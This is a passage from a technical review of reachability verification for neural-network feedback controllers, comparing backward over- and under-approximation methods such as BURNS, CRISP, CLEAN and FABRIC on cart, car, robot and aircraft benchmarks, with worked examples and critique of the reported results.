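The baseline's results on the two harder systems are very loose. Its aircraft set fills 63% of the operating domain. Akinwande and colleagues attribute part of this looseness to timeouts, because the bound from an interrupted solver run can be far from the optimum. On the car, the baseline's total time equals five or six full timeouts. On the aircraft, the total time allows at most two timeouts among a dozen or more solver calls, so other causes probably matter too. One is the coarser OVERT setting that the team gave the baseline on the aircraft, because it timed out at the setting DRiPy used.

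The car's published operating domain limits its speed to 1, so it moves at most 0.2 per step, or 1 in five steps. Every state that can reach the obstacle in that time therefore lies in a box with a volume of about 72, whatever the controller does. The baseline and one-pass DRiPy both returned larger boxes, and only the refined set is smaller.

The published domain also looks like a mistake, because the car starts at a speed of about 1.5, which is outside it. If the experiments used speeds up to 2, the simple limit rises to about 490, which is still well below the baseline's volumes. If they used the published domain, the sets leave out any approach to the obstacle at speeds above 1.

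All three aircraft networks also give the same volumes to three digits, 25,700 before refinement and 125 after it. The networks learned from the same expert, so similar sets are plausible, but agreement this close suggests that the boxes depend more on the plant bounds and the domain than on the networks.

The experiments isolate the effect of the refinement loop by comparing DRiPy with and without it. They don't include BReach-MILP with the same loop, so they don't show how much polyhedral enclosures would add if both methods refined their domains. Akinwande and colleagues also don't report an estimate of the true sets, so we don't know how much larger the refined sets still are.

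### How the cost grows

The number of binary variables for the network is proportional to the number of neurons and to the number of steps in the program. For the largest car controller, a five-step program can have up to 5,000 binary variables.

The enclosures grow much faster with the number of variables in each nonlinear term. With N breakpoints in each of d variables, the grid has up to (N − 1)ᵈ·d! simplices. The table shows the counts for five breakpoints per variable under the compact encoding by Akinwande and colleagues from the second section.

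| Variables in the term | Simplices | Binary variables, compact encoding | Continuous weights, compact encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 96 |
| 3 | 384 | 9 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 13 | 30,720 |
| 6 | 2,949,120 | 22 | 20,643,840 |

The key quantity is the number of variables that appear together in one nonlinear term, which can be far smaller than the number of states. The cart and the car both have four states, but the cart's only nonlinear term is a sine of one variable. One-pass DRiPy took under 3 seconds for the cart, even with 600 neurons, and about a minute for the car with 250. Network size mattered less than the plant. Quadrupling the neurons in the car's controller raised the time from 61 to 101 seconds.

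Refinement also reduces the number of pieces needed to bound the plant. By the formula M h²/8, halving the width of a variable's range halves the number of pieces needed for the same error. If all the ranges halve, a grid over three variables needs an eighth as many cells.

Longer horizons still require a lot of computation. When Akinwande and colleagues combined backward sets with forward analysis, they ran only two to five steps backward and covered the rest forward. The six-state aircraft is the largest nonlinear loop for which they report backward sets.

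Forward analysis has gone further. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues replace the MILPs with linear bounds that a graphics processor passes through the plant and the network together. Where the bounds are too loose, their algorithm, CLIPPER, splits the range of a neuron or state variable and bounds each part separately. It computed 20 steps for an aircraft model with 12 states in 14.6 seconds, but the property was false and so could not be verified. On the car, it computed 50 steps in 79 seconds, while OvertPoly took 3,941. Every tool in the comparison that could attempt a quadrotor with 12 states failed on it, including CLIPPER.

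CLIPPER has no backward version yet. But its plant bounds are linear functions of the state that hold over a box, and DRIP's refinement step requires such functions for the closed loop. A combined method could refine domains for nonlinear plants without MILPs and handle tanh controllers, which FABRIC's ReLU encoding excludes. The combined method's bounds on the network would not be exact, so it would need to split neurons or domains to match FABRIC's precision.

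## Sets of states guaranteed to reach a goal

The refined boxes are over-approximations, which suit proofs of avoidance. Proving that a system reaches a goal, such as a charging dock, requires an under-approximation. The plant bounds and network encodings from the earlier sections can also produce one, but their errors then remove states from the set instead of adding them.

### How relaxation error shrinks the set

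A state belongs to an over-approximation if at least one of the next states that the plant bounds allow is in the target. It belongs to an under-approximation only if all of them are, because any of them could be the true next state.

For the closed loop f(x) = 0.8x with the goal [−0.05, 0.05], the true backprojection set has a half-width of 0.0625. If the analysis bounds the next state only to within ±0.03, then 0.8x must lie at least 0.03 inside the edges of the goal, and the half-width falls to 0.02/0.8 = 0.025. With an error of ±0.06, the range of possible next states is 0.12 wide, which is wider than the goal's 0.1, so the analysis cannot guarantee that any state reaches the goal, even though a system that starts at 0 stays in the goal forever.

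| Error in the next state | Half-width of under-approximation | Half-width of over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.06 | Empty | 0.1375 |

The over-approximation gets gradually worse as the error grows, but the under-approximation becomes empty once the error exceeds the goal's half-width in any state variable, however good the controller is. In the Duffing test by Zhang and colleagues, the unrefined error in the next velocity slightly exceeded the target's half-height. If that target had been a goal, the under-approximation would have been empty without refinement, but one refinement pass reduced the error to well below the half-height.

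The excess in an over-approximation builds up over several steps. Under-approximations follow the same recursion with the error subtracted, so one of half-width w becomes one of half-width (w − η)/0.8 a step earlier, where η is the error per step.

| Steps back | True half-width | η = 0.005 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
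| 3 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.050 | Empty |

The set grows with each step back only while η is below 0.2w, the distance the controller moves a state at the edge of the set toward 0 in one step. If η is larger, the set shrinks with each step back and eventually becomes empty.

### States that may arrive and states that must

Akinwande and colleagues apply the same distinction between "some" and "every" to disturbances such as wind. Their "may" set contains the states that reach the target under some disturbance, and their "must" set contains those that reach it under every disturbance. Suppose the closed loop maps x to 0.8x + d, with d anywhere between −0.02 and 0.02. For the target [−0.05, 0.05], the "must" set has a half-width of 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375 and the "may" set has one of 0.07/0.8 = 0.0875. A start at 0.05 belongs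 only to the "may" set. It ends between 0.02 and 0.06, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the target if that is a goal, or to miss it if that is an obstacle.

Relaxation error adds to the effect of the disturbance. If the plant bounds add an error of 0.01, the computed "must" set shrinks further, to a half-width of 0.025, and the computed "may" set grows to 0.1. Tighter plant bounds can recover the loss from relaxation, but no analysis can recover the loss from the wind, because that loss is a property of the system.

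Disturbances can also change the time of arrival. Suppose a token moves forward one or two squares per step and the goal is squares 3 and 4. From square 0, the token always lands on the goal at the second or third step. But it may be on square 2 after two steps, and it may have passed the goal to square 5 or 6 after three, so square 0 is not in the "must" set for any single step count. The forward and backward arrival conditions that Akinwande and colleagues use would both exclude square 0, because they require a fixed arrival step for each starting state. A recursion that accepts a state if every next state is either in the goal or already accepted would include it.

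### BURNS: finding the nearest state that fails

Earlier work computed under-approximations for linear plants. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) extended them to discrete-time nonlinear plants. The algorithm first appeared in a 2025 preprint, which is the source of the proof details and measurements below.

BURNS borrows an idea from the analysis of image classifiers. To test how robust a classifier is, researchers look for the smallest change to a picture that changes the label from "cat" to something else, and every smaller change is then harmless. BURNS replaces the picture with a starting state and looks for the nearest state whose trajectory misses the goal. For the set k steps back, it works as follows:

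1. Chain k copies of the loop into one MILP, with OVERT's bounds on the plant and the exact ReLU encoding of the network, all valid over a domain D.
2. Find a centre c. The algorithm draws points from D, simulates each for k steps, and keeps one that lands in the goal. The points come from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them evenly.
3. Minimise the radius r, subject to |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ r for every coordinate i and to the state after k steps lying outside the goal or on its boundary.
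4. Add the box with centre c and radius r to the set for k steps back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of centres, then move on to k + 1.

The condition in step 3 is not convex, because a state can leave the goal through any of its faces. For a goal { y : Hy ≤ h }, the condition is that the largest entry of Hy − h is at least 0. A MILP can express that maximum using a number of binary variables proportional to the number of faces.

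In the one-dimensional example with an error of 0.03, the nearest state to the centre 0.01 that could miss the goal is 0.025, so r = 0.015 and the box is [−0.005, 0.025]. The centre −0.01 gives the box [−0.025, 0.005], and the union of the two boxes is the whole under-approximation [−0.025, 0.025]. With an error of 0.06, the centre itself could miss the goal, so r = 0 and the box is a single point.

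The boxes have the same radius in every coordinate. BURNS can also use diamond-shaped balls, which need only linear constraints, or round ones, which turn the problem into a mixed-integer convex program.

### Why the boxes are safe to claim

Suppose that x is closer to c than the optimal radius, and that some relaxed trajectory from x ends outside the goal. Then x satisfies all the constraints with a smaller radius, which contradicts the optimum. So every relaxed trajectory from x ends in the goal. The true trajectory is one of them, because the bounds contain the plant at each of the k steps.

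The preprint uses a longer argument to reach the same result. One of its lemmas defines the relaxed plant only on states that already reach the goal, where the claim holds trivially. In the algorithm, the relaxed plant also covers states that miss the goal. For the proof to work in that case, "reaches the goal" must mean "reaches it for every possible next state", which the optimisation enforces.

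The guarantee also depends on the domain D, because the program searches for failing states only within D. Suppose the loop maps x to 0.8x with no error, the goal is [−0.05, 0.05], D is [−0.05, 0.1] and the centre is −0.02. The nearest failing states are just below −0.0625, outside D, but the nearest ones within D are just above 0.0625. The program therefore returns a radius of 0.0825, which gives the box [−0.1025, 0.0625]. This box contains −0.1, which moves to −0.08 and misses the goal.

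If D extends past the true backprojection sets on every side, the program finds the failing states just beyond their edges, so this error can't occur. Sidrane and Tumova choose D from simulated trajectories and enlarge it if it turns out not to contain the sets. Simulations can't prove that D is large enough, although they can show that it is too small.

If a solver reaches its time limit before finishing, the best solution it has found gives a radius that may be too large. The lower bound the solver has proven is safe to use instead, though it may still be 0.

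### Checking a starting region

A system reaches the goal within k steps if every starting state lies in at least one of the boxes. BURNS looks for a counterexample, a state in the starting region but outside every box. Checking the boxes one at a time isn't enough, because the starting region may be spread across several. A state is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one of the sides, and encoding this again takes binary variables, one per side. Two state variables, seven steps and 15 boxes per step require 4 × 7 × 15 = 420 of them. If the program has no solution, the system is proven to reach the goal within k steps.

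The boxes may have different step counts, so some starting states can reach the goal after three steps and others after six. The backward condition of Akinwande and colleagues doesn't allow this.

The program treats a state on the boundary of a box as outside it, so the boxes have to overlap. For example, the boxes [0, 1] and [1, 2] cover the starting region [0.5, 1.5], but the program returns x = 1 as a counterexample. This rule can make the program reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one.

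### The robot test

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on the ground robot of Rober and colleagues, which moves at constant speed while the network outputs only the heading. The network has three layers of 10 ReLU neurons. The goal is the rectangle [4, 6] × [6, 7], and the analysis goes back seven steps of one second each. They drew 10,000 random samples per step to estimate how much of each true set the boxes covered.

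| Boxes per step | 1 step back | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | All steps together | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 67% | 32% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 81% | 84% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

With 15 or 25 boxes per step, but not with five, BURNS proved that every start in [−1.5, −1] × [4.1, 4.6] reaches the goal. For a second starting region, [−2.25, −1.75] × [3.5, 4], the check failed at all three settings. The preprint labels that region unsafe, but a failed check shows only that the boxes don't cover it. Each check took less than 0.1 seconds.

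The team attributes the falling coverage to plant error that builds up over the steps. They set OVERT's relative error tolerance to one part in a million, though, so plant error would matter only if the loop strongly amplified small deviations. The shape of the sets is another possible cause, because squares cover long or curved sets poorly. The placement of the centres also seems to matter, since coverage in the five-box row jumps up and down instead of falling steadily.

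The seventh step took more than half of the total time because its programs contain seven copies of the network and the plant. Sidrane and Tumova suggest hybrid-symbolic computation as a remedy. The test used one system with two state variables.

### Cutting an over-approximation down to size

In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues first over-approximate the "may" set. This outer set contains the "must" set, because any state that must reach the goal also may. They then search the outer set for the largest box whose forward image lies inside the goal. A forward analysis over-approximates that image under every admissible disturbance, so every state in a box that passes the check is guaranteed to reach the goal.

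A mistake in the outer set can make the result smaller but not wrong, because the check doesn't rely on the outer set. This matters for the multi-step programs from the previous section, where a shared domain can leave out valid starting states.

The forward check can also bound the plant over the candidate box alone, so the plant error shrinks with the candidate. In the loop with cancelling curves from the section on combining errors, using two pieces per curve on [−1, 1] gives an error of 0.25 in the next state, and no state provably reaches the goal [−0.05, 0.05]. On a candidate [−w, w], the error is w²/4, so the check passes if 0.8w + w²/4 ≤ 0.05. The largest such w is 0.0613, close to the true 0.0625. BURNS bounds the plant over all of D, but it could instead use a refined outer set, with a margin around it, as its domain.

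The three algorithms differ in how they choose the candidate.

**SHARP** keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks its sides, with a separate factor for each coordinate. It finds the factors by a line search based on golden-section search, and each trial requires a forward analysis. It needs no samples, but it can take many trials. Akinwande and colleagues chose golden-section search on the grounds that it typically needs fewer trials than binary search. However, if each trial only checks whether the box passes, binary search should need fewer, since it takes about 7 trials to narrow an interval a hundredfold and golden-section search takes about 10.

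**CRISP** spreads samples over the outer set and marks a sample as positive if its forward set lies in the goal. It then finds the largest box inside the convex hull of the positive samples (the smallest convex shape that contains them). With a suitable measure of size, finding this box is a convex program, and only the final candidate needs a full forward analysis.

**CLEAN** keeps the negative samples instead and searches for the largest box that contains none of them. Each negative sample must lie beyond at least one side of the box. Encoding this condition requires binary variables, so the optimization problem grows with the number of samples and state variables.

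If a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, it becomes the new outer set and the search starts again, up to ten times.

The methods give different results on the squaring map x ↦ x². If the goal is [0.81, 1.21], the states that reach it lie in [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1]. With an outer box of [−1.1, 1.1], SHARP returns no set, because every box it tries contains 0, which maps to itself and so misses the goal. CRISP's positive samples lie at both ends of the outer box, so their hull includes the gap between the two intervals. This makes the candidate nearly as large as the outer box, and later passes barely change it.

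CLEAN finds one of the two intervals, but its box extends to the nearest negative sample, slightly beyond the interval, so the box must shrink before the check can pass. Akinwande and colleagues describe an optional step that samples the candidate and shrinks it until no negative samples remain.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* had already outlined the three methods under other names. Its version of the first method uses a single shrinking factor for all coordinates.

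### How they compare with BURNS

Akinwande and colleagues compared the three algorithms with their own reimplementation of BURNS, using the same systems and networks as for the over-approximations. All sets are for five steps back from the goal. Each cell gives the run time and the set's volume in units of 0.0001.

| System, neurons per layer | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
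| Cart, 50 | 33 s, 6.35 | 7 s, 0.19 | 9 s, 3.82 | 7 s, 0.024 |
| Cart, 100 | 33 s, 6.35 | 7 s, 0.19 | 9 s, 3.82 | 7 s, 0.024 |
| Cart, 200 | 66 s, 4.70 | 11 s, 0.77 | 14 s, 3.84 | 10 s, 0.024 |
| Car, 250 | 606 s, none | 158 s, 59 | 137 s, 194 | 50 s, 167 |
| Car, 500 | 1,524 s, none | 126 s, 59 | 117 s, 343 | 36 s, 147 |
| Car, 1,000 | 1,001 s, none | 219 s, 59 | 191 s, 86 | 73 s, 161 |
| Aircraft, 32 | 558 s, none | 18,041 s, 1.31 | 5,297 s, 6.86 | 13,828 s, 4.05 |
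| Aircraft, 64 | Failed | 18,528 s, 1.31 | 5,724 s, 6.68 | 14,280 s, 4.47 |
| Aircraft, 128 | Failed | 17,834 s, 1.31 | 5,401 s, 6.83 | 13,455 s, 4.05 |

On the cart, BURNS took four to five times as long as CRISP and returned sets 1.2 to 1.7 times as large. In four dimensions, a set 1.7 times as large is only about 14% wider in each coordinate. The published BURNS times for the two smaller cart networks are identical to the hundredth of a second, which looks like a copying error.

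On the car, BURNS returned no set with a positive volume. One likely cause is the 600-second solver time limit. The first run took 606 seconds, about as long as one such limit, and an interrupted minimisation may guarantee only a radius of 0. Another likely cause is coarse plant bounds, since the comparison used a relative tolerance of 0.005 rather than the 0.000001 used in the robot test. Finer bounds might have given a set, but they would also have made the programs larger.

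BURNS failed on the aircraft at the sampling stage. The aircraft's operating domain has a volume of about 590,000, so even 50 million samples, the most that fitted in memory, give only one sample per 0.012 units of volume. A set the size of CRISP's, about 0.0007, would probably contain none. CRISP and CLEAN avoid this problem by sampling only from the outer set.

The comparison may understate what BURNS can do. Akinwande and colleagues report its best result from ten attempts, which suggests that each figure describes a single box, whereas the original algorithm returns the union of many boxes. They also note that BURNS sets are assumed to be valid by construction, while their own sets pass a forward check. Running that check on each BURNS box would remove BURNS's dependence on a well-chosen domain.

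Among the new algorithms, CRISP gave the largest set in eight of the nine cases, and CLEAN did so on the largest car network. SHARP always returned a valid set, but it took about five hours on the aircraft, more than three times as long as CRISP. CLEAN's sets on the cart have about 1/160 of the volume of CRISP's. This may be partly because CRISP and CLEAN maximise the sum of a box's half-widths instead of its volume, and that sum can favour a long, thin box over a compact one.

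The paper doesn't estimate the true "must" sets, so the share of them that the boxes cover is unknown. Of these experiments, only the robot test measured coverage.

### Meeting the forward analysis halfway

An under-approximation also helps when it doesn't cover the starting region, because a forward analysis can use it as a larger goal. FABRIC runs the forward analysis for most of the horizon and checks whether the resulting set lies inside the under-approximation computed back from the goal. If it does, the system reaches the goal.

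For the car, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the last three of 50 forward steps in this way, using CRISP. Proving arrival took 261 to 385 seconds, compared with 1,158 to 2,928 seconds for forward analysis alone. Forward analysis also proves avoidance in the same run, but FABRIC needs a second run for that. The two FABRIC runs together were still two to four times faster than forward analysis.

On the cart, forward analysis alone took two to three seconds, and the proof of arrival with FABRIC took 10 to 17 seconds. On the aircraft, the backward part covered only two of the ten steps, yet the proof of arrival took 20% to 48% longer than forward analysis alone. Finding and checking an under-approximation in six dimensions took more time than it saved.
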